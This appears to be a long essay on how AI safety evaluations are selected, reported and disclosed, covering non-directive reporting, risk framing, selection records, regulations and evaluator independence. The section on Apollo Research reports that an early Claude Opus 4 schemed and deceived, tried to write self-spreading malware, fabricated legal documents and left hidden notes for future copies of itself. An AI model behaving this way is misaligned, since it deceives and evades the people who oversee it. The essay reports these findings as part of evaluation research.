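Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings, but it has business ties to companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises tests that leading developers use before release. Kolter also joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A developer that has already used Gray Swan's attacks to improve a model may do better on the tracker than one that hasn't, even if their models are equally safe against other attackers. The partnership with Nvidia doesn't seem to have led to a good result, since Nemotron came last on prompt injection.

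The choice of benchmarks will also influence what developers compete on. If a buyer averaged the 17 benchmarks with equal weight, a developer that cut its model's failure rate on one benchmark by 30 percentage points would improve the average by about 1.8 points, whether the failures were excessive token use or help with biological weapons. Reducing token use is probably easier, so a developer interested only in its rank would start there. Buyers can avoid creating this incentive by comparing models on the few benchmarks that matter for their use.

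Good results may also make people less careful. A commenter on the LessWrong post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* worries that even honest evaluations could leave people less afraid of AI and more complacent. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the tracker or any similar table has this effect.

To check whether its race to the top is happening, Gray Swan could keep a second, unpublished set of tests for the same dangers and run both sets on each new model. Equal progress on both would suggest that models are becoming safer in the areas the tracker covers. But a developer could improve on both sets by moving staff away from risks the tracker leaves out, so an outside group would also need to follow several of those risks.

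## Reporting results without steering the decision

CAISI announced its DeepSeek results together with the US Commerce Secretary's warning against relying on foreign AI. An evaluator can instead report the findings and their limits and leave the conclusion to the people who have to decide. The idea of non-directive reporting comes from genetic counselling, where clinicians have long argued about whether anyone can really do it.

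### The principle in genetic counselling

Genetic counsellors help people who may have inherited a disease or may pass one on. For example, a young woman whose father has Huntington's disease, an incurable brain condition, might have to decide whether to take a test that would show if she will develop it too. *Shared decision making and non-directiveness in genetic counselling* (Elwyn, Gray and Clarke, 2000) describes the non-directive approach as helping clients reach the best decision from their own perspective, without guiding them towards any particular one.

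The method owes much to the psychologist Carl Rogers. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* explains his distinction between directive counselling, in which the counsellor defines the client's problem, identifies its causes and suggests solutions, and non-directive counselling, in which the client defines the problem and sets the goals. Non-directive counselling suits predictive testing because the decision profoundly affects the patient and hardly affects the counsellor.

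Geneticists also have a historical reason to leave decisions to patients. Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson (2018), in *Ethics in genetic counselling*, trace it to eugenics, the attempt to improve a population through selective breeding. Sweden, the United States and many other countries forcibly sterilised people they considered unfit to have children, and Nazi Germany killed patients it considered unfit to live. Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson conclude that genetic services must put individual patients and families first, and that any benefit to the population should be only a by-product.

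Proponents of active non-directiveness compare simply handing over the facts and withdrawing to abandoning the patient. They want the counsellor to raise matters that the client has avoided and ask what she would do if the result were unclear. She may change her mind, but the decision is still hers. Doctors can easily overlook this part of the job. The Polish geneticists surveyed in *The Directiveness that Dare Not Speak Its Name* stressed full information and non-interference, and fewer of them mentioned helping the patient to decide.

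### Clarke's objection

Clarke (1991) objected in the Lancet paper *Is non-directive genetic counselling possible?* that offering a test implies a recommendation. If a clinic routinely offers pregnant women a test for a genetic condition, they may infer that a sensible person would take it. They may also infer that they should end the pregnancy if the test finds the condition, because the clinic must have a reason to look for it. Careful wording in the consultation comes too late to prevent these inferences.

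Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson describe how routine adds to the pressure: patients may go along with screening without noticing that they have a choice, especially if staff say that most people have the test. One reply is that staff can counteract this by explaining that the test is optional and discussing what could follow from it. Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson think a neutral offer is difficult but perhaps not impossible. The objection is also weaker when a family already knows the disease well and asks for the test. Another reply is that withholding a test isn't neutral either, because the clinic then makes the decision for the patient.

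Choosing the tests for a safety battery has the same effect as the clinic's offer. Suppose an evaluator runs ten tests of hacking and none of manipulation, then reports the results in neutral language. The managers who read the report will discuss hacking, and if one of them asks about manipulation, there will be no result to compare. Neutral wording cannot correct for the choice of tests, so the evaluator also has to name the risks that the battery leaves out. The next section covers the selection record, which gives the reasons for leaving them out.

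### Where AI evaluators stand

The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), said that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". It added that it is not a regulator and is not responsible for companies' release decisions. The main reason for this position, according to the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is that the science is too young for evaluations to serve as certification.

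The institute is still directive in some respects. It gives developers feedback they can use to strengthen their safeguards. It also wants capability thresholds that trigger certain actions, and wants evaluators to define in advance which results would exceed them. Under such a rule, the institute would not need to recommend anything after a test, because the rule would already specify what should happen.

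The institute publishes only part of its results and keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. If it publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether the results were good, bad or too sensitive to release. In *Safety first?*, written shortly before the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the UK approach for failing to give appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe. It called for testing in specific contexts alongside each sector's regulators, and for legal powers to replace voluntary cooperation. Blunter reporting would not meet most of these demands, because they require more authority and different tests.

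Bengio and colleagues state that their International AI Safety Report "does not make specific policy recommendations". Its expert panel includes representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and neither the panel nor the Report endorses any regulatory approach. The Report says policymakers may lock in ineffective measures if they act too early and may leave society vulnerable if they wait for conclusive data, but it lets them decide how much evidence is enough.

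Clarke's objection applies here too. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. A minister who reads only the new edition will probably spend more time on biological weapons than on biased hiring software, even though the Report doesn't recommend prioritizing either. The Report reduces this problem by stating what it leaves out and pointing to a United Nations panel that considers broader concerns.

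### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research took the opposite approach with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had hired the company to test an early version of the model for sabotage and deception, partly to find blind spots in Anthropic's own assessment. According to Apollo's summary, quoted in Anthropic's May 2025 system card, the early version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading malware, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself.

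Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice, and that the model was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed. But Apollo advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally" because the model schemed and deceived at such high rates when deception served its goals.

Anthropic replied in the system card that the findings largely matched its own. It said most of the behaviour occurred because the early version readily obeyed harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a conversation. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and it never used a typical prompt for a helpful and honest assistant. Some settings also looked artificial, with companies given names like "SocialMedia Co.". Anthropic said this left the absolute level of risk uncertain, but it still found the increase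 since Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several kinds of changes to training. Afterwards the model very rarely obeyed such prompts.

Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It ran similar scenarios itself and concluded that the model now behaved roughly like other released models. A commenter on the forum post *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it a strange choice not to hire Apollo again for the final evaluations. The criticism is fair, because the company that had made the corrections was also judging whether they had worked. However, Anthropic could not easily have repeated Apollo's tests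 itself. In a later report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) says that Apollo had not shared the full details of its evaluations.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much Apollo's advice contributed to the corrections, since the company had already seen similar behaviour. The advice also depended on more than the test results. Apollo said the model schemed very often but was too weak to do catastrophic damage. Someone could accept both findings and still let researchers use the model under close supervision. Apollo evidently gave more weight to the scheming, which is a defensible value judgement but not something the tests measured.

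### Arguments for and against staying neutral

An evaluator that recommended a release has a reason to play down problems that appear later, because they would reflect badly on its advice. One that only reports results can publish bad news with less embarrassment. Reporting only results also leaves the developer clearly responsible for the decision, since a company that released a harmful model could not excuse itself by saying that an outside evaluator had approved it.

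Neutral reporting also leaves value judgements to people who have to answer for them. A test might show that a model's medical advice is right 98% of the time. Whether this is good enough depends on how many users would otherwise see a doctor and how bad the mistakes are. Evaluators have no special authority on how to weigh the two. Government ministers answer to voters, and company boards to shareholders and courts, while evaluators often answer only to their clients and funders.

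But the evaluator may understand the result better than anyone else. Apollo's staff had compared the early Opus 4 with other frontier models, while a board member reading the summary might not know whether the model's rate of deception was alarming or ordinary. Withholding the comparison would be unhelpful. Once the evaluator gives it, the reader can often guess the evaluator's opinion, so leaving that opinion out does little to make the report more neutral.

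Readers may also mistake an evaluator's silence for approval. A developer may truthfully write that an independent institute tested its model, and a customer may assume that the institute was satisfied. The evaluator usually states in its own documents that a test is not a certificate, but the customer may never read them.

The most important difference from genetic counselling is who bears the consequences. A client who takes a Huntington's test will live with the result herself, although it also affects her relatives. When a developer releases a model that could help criminals, most of the possible victims have no say. Respect for a person's choices about her own life cannot justify the same deference to a company whose choices endanger strangers. The other arguments for neutrality still apply, but without this one the case for it is much weaker in AI than in genetics.

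METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low (METR, 2025). Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of misaligned reasoning by "instinct" without the evaluations making this obvious. METR recommended further tests and tracking incidents, but it did not tell Anthropic whether to keep offering the models.

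A May 2026 review shows why the grounds for a verdict matter. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from automated AI research, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the company's report. Its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 helped persuade it, as did the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. Readers would have overestimated Anthropic's evidence if METR had published only its agreement, and might have overestimated the danger if it had published only its criticism of that evidence.

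### How wording changes choices

Evaluators also have to choose how to express a number. Studies of medical decisions show that this choice can have a large effect on what people decide, even when the underlying facts are the same. In *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) ran a randomised online trial in which 2,978 people imagined that they had high cholesterol and had to decide whether to take statins, drugs that lower it. The pills would reduce the share of people like them who develop heart disease within ten years from 6% to about 4%.

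One group learned that statins reduce the risk by 30%, a relative figure, and 74% chose the pills. The other five groups saw the same effect in absolute formats, such as the difference between the two risks or the number of people affected, and 51% to 56% of each group chose the pills. With about 500 people in each group, gaps of around 20 percentage points are very unlikely to be due to chance.

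The format mattered about as much as people's own priorities. Before seeing the figures, participants rated how much they would mind heart disease, the cost and taking a daily pill. For people at the lower quartile of the resulting score, to whom the benefits matter less, the trial's statistical model predicts that 66% would take statins after seeing the relative figure. For people at the upper quartile, to whom the benefits matter more, it predicts 63% after seeing an absolute figure. Confidence in the decision was about the same in all six groups, so people swayed by the relative figure probably didn't notice.

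The trial was limited because the decision was hypothetical, the participants were volunteers, and 63% of them had at least 17 years of education. Among participants shown natural frequencies, which are plain counts such as 6 people in 100, 86% said they understood the information well or very well, compared with 73% to 78% in the other groups.

Professionals are not immune. Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld (2013), in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, asked Swedish family doctors at lectures whether they would take a drug themselves:

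| What the drug does | Wording as a lower risk | Said yes | Wording as a better chance of staying well | Said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents cardiovascular death over ten years | Reduces the risk by 50% | 68% | Raises the chance of avoiding it from 98% to 99% | 18% |
| Prevents a cardiovascular event over three to four years | Reduces the risk by 33% | 86% | Raises the chance of avoiding it from 97% to 98% | 16% |

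This study is weaker evidence than the trial. The lecturer showed the same audiences both wordings, always in the same order, without random assignment. One wording is relative and describes a loss (becoming ill), while the other is absolute and describes a gain (staying well), so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from describing gains instead of losses. The relative wording also leaves out how likely the illness is to begin with.

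Neither study involved people deciding whether to release an AI model, who may have specialists to question the numbers. But AI companies also use relative figures, as OpenAI did for its October 2025 mental health update. A 65% reduction in undesirable answers could mean a fall from 20% of answers to 7%, or from 0.2% to 0.07%. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by giving the number of failures and attempts for both models.

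### One result written in three ways

Suppose an outside evaluator tests whether a chatbot would help someone secretly track a former partner. Testers make 400 attempts, each based on a different scenario. The chatbot gives usable help in 12, and its predecessor did so in 6 of another 400. The developer's limit is 5%. All the figures are invented.

A reassuring report could read:

> The chatbot resisted 97% of attempts to misuse it for stalking, comfortably within the developer's limit. Its predecessor resisted 98.5%.

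An alarming one could read:

> The new chatbot helps stalkers twice as often as the old one did. Testers repeatedly got usable advice on secretly tracking a victim.

The numbers in both reports are correct, but a manager who read only one of them would get a very different impression from a colleague who read the other. The word "comfortably" also claims more than a sample of 400 can support. A non-directive report takes more space:

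> The chatbot gave usable help in 12 of 400 attempts (3%) and withheld it in 388. Its predecessor gave such help in 6 of 400 (1.5%). The chatbot's true rate for attempts like these is probably between 1.7% and 5.2% (95% confidence). The increase of 1.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 2.1 points, so it may be due to chance. Testers wrote only in English, stopped after seven messages and did not give the chatbot web search or location tools. They chose difficult scenarios, so the results do not show how often ordinary users would get such help. The developer set its limit of 5% before the test, without consulting anyone who represents victims of stalking. The evaluator took no part in setting the limit and does not endorse it.

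The report then sets out what someone would have to believe in order to choose each option:

| Option | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Release now | The true rate is below 5%, and a rate just below 5% would be acceptable for this harm |
| Release with a filter for tracking requests | The filter blocks most of these attempts, which nobody has tested yet |
| Make another 1,200 attempts first | A clearer answer is worth the delay; if the overall rate stayed at 3%, the range would narrow to about 2.3% to 4% |
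| Hold the release and retrain | Retraining would lower the rate, and people would meanwhile be safer with the old chatbot |

This version still guides the reader somewhat. The evaluator chose to test for stalking, listed four options and left out others, such as limiting the chatbot to verified adults. Managers in a hurry may also read only the first line, which is why it gives the successes along with the failures. To check for a slant, the evaluator can show the draft to several colleagues and ask which option they think the writer prefers. If most name the same one, the wording or the order probably needs to change.

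The evaluator can help managers think through their decision without steering it, and can do this before the test, when nobody has a result to defend. It could ask them what they would do if the rate came out at 2%, at 8%, or at 3% with an uncertainty range that extends past the limit.

### When an evaluator should recommend a decision

Genetic counsellors make exceptions to the principle, and some of these apply to AI. Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson accept that a doctor has a recommendation to make when a test for an inherited cancer risk has clear medical benefits. Similarly, an evaluator has one to make when a result supports the same decision on any reasonable view of the downsides. If a model gave working instructions for a nerve agent in most attempts and had no filter, it would be evasive to list "release now" as one option among four.

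A second exception applies when people who have no part in the decision are in danger. Clarke and Wallgren-Pettersson discuss when counsellors should encourage, and perhaps persuade, patients to tell relatives about an inherited risk, since some relatives could then get protective screening. An evaluator that finds a severe danger to the public has a similar reason to press the developer to act or to warn others. The more severe and irreversible the harm, the less certain the evaluator needs to be before speaking up.

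Decision-makers may also ask for advice directly. *‘It’s a nightmare’* reports interviews with genetics professionals in Germany and Switzerland, who said that parents often asked them what they would do. Some never answered, and others did if the parents seemed helpless or were under time pressure. A developer's board is rarely helpless, and an evaluator that refuses to answer withholds relevant expertise. The evaluator can answer once it has delivered its full findings, so that the board can check the advice against them.

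The evaluator should also speak up if its silence is misleading people. If the results were poor and the company still advertises that the evaluator tested its model, the evaluator should say publicly that it did not approve the model. It can only do this if the contract allows it, so it has to secure that right before testing begins.

An evaluator that makes a recommendation should say so openly and keep it separate from the findings. It should explain which value judgements the recommendation relies on and which version of the model or report it covers. METR (2026) specified the version when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote separate reviews of two versions of the report and promised an updated review if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions.

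An evaluator that recommends against release should also state the conditions for withdrawing that recommendation. Apollo named the version and gave the reason for its advice in its summary, but set no such condition. It could have advised Anthropic not to deploy the model until a corrected version deceived no more often than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the same tests. Anthropic would then have had a definite standard to meet, and readers of the system card could have seen whether the company had met it.

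## Disclosing how the battery was chosen and changed

A system card gives the results that a developer chose to report. Readers usually can't tell which other tests the developer considered, or ran and left out, and this affects how much weight they should give the published results.

Suppose a system card reports that a model passed six tests. Assume that a safe model has an independent 95% chance of passing each test and an unsafe one a 60% chance. If the developer named the six tests beforehand, a safe model would pass them all 74% of the time (0.95⁶) and an unsafe one 5% of the time (0.6⁶), so six passes are about 16 times as likely for a safe model. If the developer instead ran ten tests and reported only six that the model passed, the system card would look the same. But an unsafe model would pass at least six of the ten 63% of the time and a safe one almost always, so a report of six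 passes is only about 1.6 times as likely for a safe model. A reader who initially thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should be 94% confident that it is safe in the first case and 61% in the second.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways companies have reported results selectively. Some have reported results only for models with safeguards in place, which can hide dangerous abilities. In tests of general ability, companies have tried several variants of a model on the same benchmark, or compared their model with competitors' outdated scores. McCaslin and colleagues think similar practices could occur in safety tests.

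### The eight items of a selection record

A selection record is a written account of how a team put its battery together. It has eight items:

1. The decision that the results are meant to inform.
2. The risks the team considered, including those it left out. It lists risks it judged minor separately from those for which it had no adequate test.
3. The criteria for judging tests, and which of them took priority.
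4. The tests the team rejected, with a reason for each.
5. The tests it ran but did not report, with their scores. Abandoned runs count too.
6. The pass marks, the date on which the team fixed them and the date of the first results.
7. The people who decided, and their interests, such as shares, bonuses and job offers.
8. The changes since the last version, with reasons.

Items 5 and 6 address the problem of the six passes most directly. Item 4 offers weaker protection, because a team may reject a test it expects the model to fail and give another reason. But a specialist can still judge whether that reason is good.

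The team should write and date each entry when it makes the decision. An account written after the release will probably make the choices look more orderly than they were. A dishonest team can also leave out a failed test. An auditor can look for omissions by comparing the record with the company's computing logs, where tests on an unreleased model normally leave a trace.

### A record for an invented model

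The developer in this example is about to release Wren 4, a chatbot with web search. The developer's three fraud tests are those from the earlier worked example. All names and figures are invented.

| Item | Entry for Wren 4 |
|---|---|
| Decision served | Whether to release Wren 4 to the public, and with which filters. The results are not meant for comparisons with other companies' models. |
| Risks considered | Nine. The battery covers six: fraud, self-harm, biological weapons, hacking, privacy and emotional reliance. Voter manipulation and covert sabotage lack an adequate test; the head of evaluations will review both on 1 June. The team judged defamation minor for this product. |
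| Criteria | Validity first, then the other seven criteria for individual tests. Every harm that depends on trust needs at least one test with long conversations. |
| Tests rejected | Nine of 21 candidates. Fraud test A, for example, nearly duplicates test C and is close to its ceiling. A biology uplift study would have taken four months. |
| Tests run but unreported | Two of 12. A hacking test crashed and produced no score. Wren 4 scored 71 on the second of two privacy tests, where the pass mark was 80. The team then checked 40 of that test's tasks, found faulty marking in nine and dropped the test. |
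| Pass marks | Fixed on 1 February; first results on 8 February. On 20 February the company lowered the mark for emotional reliance from 90 to 85, after Wren 4 had scored 87. |
| Who decided, and their interests | Three evaluators chose the tests. The head of product proposed the lower mark, and the chief executive approved it. All five own shares in the company. The head of product gets a bonus if Wren 4 launches by 31 March. |
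| Changes since Wren 3 | Added fraud test B. Dropped an old refusal test on which the last three models had scored above 98%. Replaced the AI judge for self-harm and re-marked Wren 3's answers with the new one. |

Wren 4's system card lists ten tests and reports that the model passed all of them. The selection record shows that 11 tests produced a score and that the model failed two of them under the original pass marks.

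The team had a good reason to distrust the second privacy test, but it looked for faults only after a bad result. If it had checked 40 tasks from the privacy test that Wren 4 passed, it might have found as many faults there. An outsider who reads the entry can ask for that check. The lower mark for emotional reliance may also be right, for instance if clinicians had advised that 90 was unrealistic, but the bonus is a reason to have someone who doesn't get one review the change.

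### What existing standards and laws require

In their standard, STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues set out what a developer should publish about its benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their checklist covers the threat model, how the test was built and marked, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the scores, comparisons with human performance, and the interpretation of the results. Developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. They should also describe what would prove their conclusions wrong and say whether they registered those conditions beforehand. STREAM covers the sixth item of a selection record well.

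The STREAM checklist has no questions about tests that a developer rejected or left out, so a developer could run ten biology tests, publish six and answer every question without mentioning the other four. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that STREAM is a standard for reporting, not for the quality of the tests. A developer could therefore follow it in full and still describe a poor test.

Barnett and Thiergart, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are concerned with what a developer infers from its tests. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind a claim of safety, and that outside experts review the justifications. If a developer argues that an existing model is safe because it did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, it relies on three main assumptions:

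- The team has considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test cannot do the dangerous task either.
- The testers brought out the model's full ability.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can find flaws in software and concludes from a low score that it can't break into a company. That conclusion follows only if the model needs this skill to break in. If it could instead persuade an employee to reveal a password, the low score would prove little.

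Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models. One is that a warning sign appears long enough before the dangerous ability. Suppose a developer tests after every fourfold increase in training computation, and the dangerous ability needs only three times as much computation as the warning sign. One round of tests might then show no warning sign, and the model tested in the next round might already be dangerous.

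Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify their assumptions about misuse, because experts can often anticipate what a criminal would try. They see no current way to justify assumptions about systems that act on their own and might find methods no human has considered. They would halt development of high-risk systems if the justifications are inadequate. Taken literally, this rule could stop much frontier development now, whatever the tests found, so few governments are likely to adopt it. But a developer can publish its assumptions, and mark those it can't justify, without accepting the rule. Barnett and Thiergart agree that the tests would still be useful, though not as an argument that the model is safe.

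Developers that sign the EU Code send a model report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market. It describes how they looked for risks, the results of all relevant evaluations, how they ran and scored those evaluations, and why they decided to proceed. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring developers to disclose tests they would otherwise leave unreported, although the developer judges which evaluations are relevant and the public gets at most a summary. When signatories update their safety frameworks, they must also send the AI Office the new version and a change log with the reasons for each change. Under a separate part of the Code, they must keep documentation about the model for at least ten years after its first release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These records could help investigators if a dispute about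 a release begins years later.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. If a developer materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also require published frameworks. A framework describes how a company intends to assess its models in general, so readers won't learn from it that the company dropped a particular privacy test in February.

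The table compares the main requirements with the eight items:

| Item | STREAM | Barnett and Thiergart | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision served | Partly | Partly | Yes | In general terms |
| Risks considered | For reported tests | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic risks |
| Criteria for tests | Partly | Partly, as assumptions | Partly | In general terms |
| Tests rejected | No | No | No | No |
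| Tests run but unreported | No | No | To the AI Office, if relevant | No |
| Pass marks | Yes, and whether set beforehand | No | Partly | Capability thresholds |
| Who decided, and their interests | No | No | Roles, but not interests | Roles, but not interests |
| Changes | No | No | To the framework | To the framework |

A developer could meet all four sets of requirements without disclosing which tests it rejected. That disclosure would add a page or two to a system card.

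### What developers' frameworks promise

Companies' published safety frameworks are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another.

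The median score was furthest below this combined best score for governance (20% against 75%), which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The gap was smallest for analysing and evaluating risks (17% against 39%). Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still developing. If so, companies could name the people responsible for a battery and record their interests without waiting for better tests.

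Several of the detailed scores are relevant to the choice of tests. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened without clear justification. They note that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat unless companies publish change logs and the reasons for each change.

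These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Scoring also involves judgement, and a young industry could hardly match aviation on every point. Vague promises may be legally safer for a company, because one that has promised only to test "as appropriate" would be hard to fine. Stelling and colleagues report that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

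The Future of Life Institute's newer rating, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), again put Anthropic first overall. OpenAI led on risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and its varied work with external testers. Outsiders can see how broad a published set is but not how many tests the company left out, so raters could also award points for publishing a record of how the tests were selected.

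### Reasons for secrecy and partial remedies

Developers have good reasons to keep some test materials private. Questions about biological weapons may contain dangerous information, leaked answers spoil a test, and companies can train their models on published questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the government department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, still recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default. The guide recommends disclosing enough for others to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it.

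Most of a selection record, such as the date on which the team fixed its pass marks and the names of the people who chose the tests, contains no test questions or answers. Publishing it would not help anyone build a weapon or train a model to pass the tests. An entry about an untested risk is more sensitive, because it might suggest to an attacker what to try. The team can shorten that entry for the public and give the full version to an auditor.

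A developer can publish a test's criteria for a good answer without publishing the questions. Outsiders can then judge whether the test addresses the right danger, but they can't find faulty questions. The developer can also publish the questions after retiring the test, which lets others check old results, though too late to affect the model's release.

A developer can also prove that it fixed its pass marks before testing, without revealing them until afterwards. It puts the marks in a file, adds random text so that nobody can guess the contents, and runs the file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns it into a short code. It publishes the code before testing and the file afterwards. Changing even one digit in the file would change the code. The developer has to announce which code belongs to which battery, since it could otherwise prepare several files with different marks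 and reveal the most convenient one.

Disclosure to an outsider covers more than any of these methods. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give the details they don't publish to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the model report. How much this helps depends on what the body is allowed to say.

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows the value and limits of this approach. METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to learn how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR had kept the right to say so, and it published a table of the important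 evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, although they can't check the conclusions.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason deserves some weight, because faster progress elsewhere would add to the risk that METR was studying. But it also serves the company's commercial interest, so an outsider should assess it.

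METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

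*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought a higher factor was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2.

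An outside reviewer can assess redactions systematically. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it considered the scope of the redactions, the company's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and how material the redactions were. A regulator with its own access to a model depends less on what the company chooses to share. Future of Life Institute (2026) describes draft EU rules that would give the European Commission access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that a provider's employees have.

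Participation can be selective too. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses this arrangement, and adds that the need for good working relationships influenced the pilot's design and some of METR's judgement calls. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report.

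### The interests of outside evaluators

The White House Accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that claims about AI safety are based on tests run by the companies or by vendors they selected, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors may have conflicts of interest beyond fees, such as owning shares in an AI company or later taking a job there. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. The seventh item of a selection record should therefore cover outside evaluators as well as the developer's staff.

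The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, has set out conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September with more than 100 signatories, has five:

1. Evaluators are independent, keep editorial control, and disclose and limit conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and their pay does not depend on their findings.
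2. Each company uses several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies may redact only for specified reasons and within a time limit.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding is secure even if they publish them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior staff who do comparable work.

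The letter cites the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of such terms and lists METR, SecureBio and the research nonprofit Transluce among the standard's early adopters. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) states that METR staff also contributed to both AEF-1 and STREAM.

Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he traces financial and staffing links between AI companies, charities associated with the effective altruism movement, and many of the member organisations. He asks whether the public would trust evaluators of oil companies if they had similar ties to the oil industry. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1, and he then criticised that standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

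Bak-Coleman's most concrete objection is that AEF-1's employment question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor, which leaves out people who have recently left, finished a consulting contract or received a job offer. Disclosure rules at scientific journals usually cover past ties too, going back 48 months at PNAS. He says one person on METR's autumn assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist entry for simultaneous employment was "No". He links to METR's own disclosures, so the example shows a gap in the checklist more than an attempt by METR to hide the talks.

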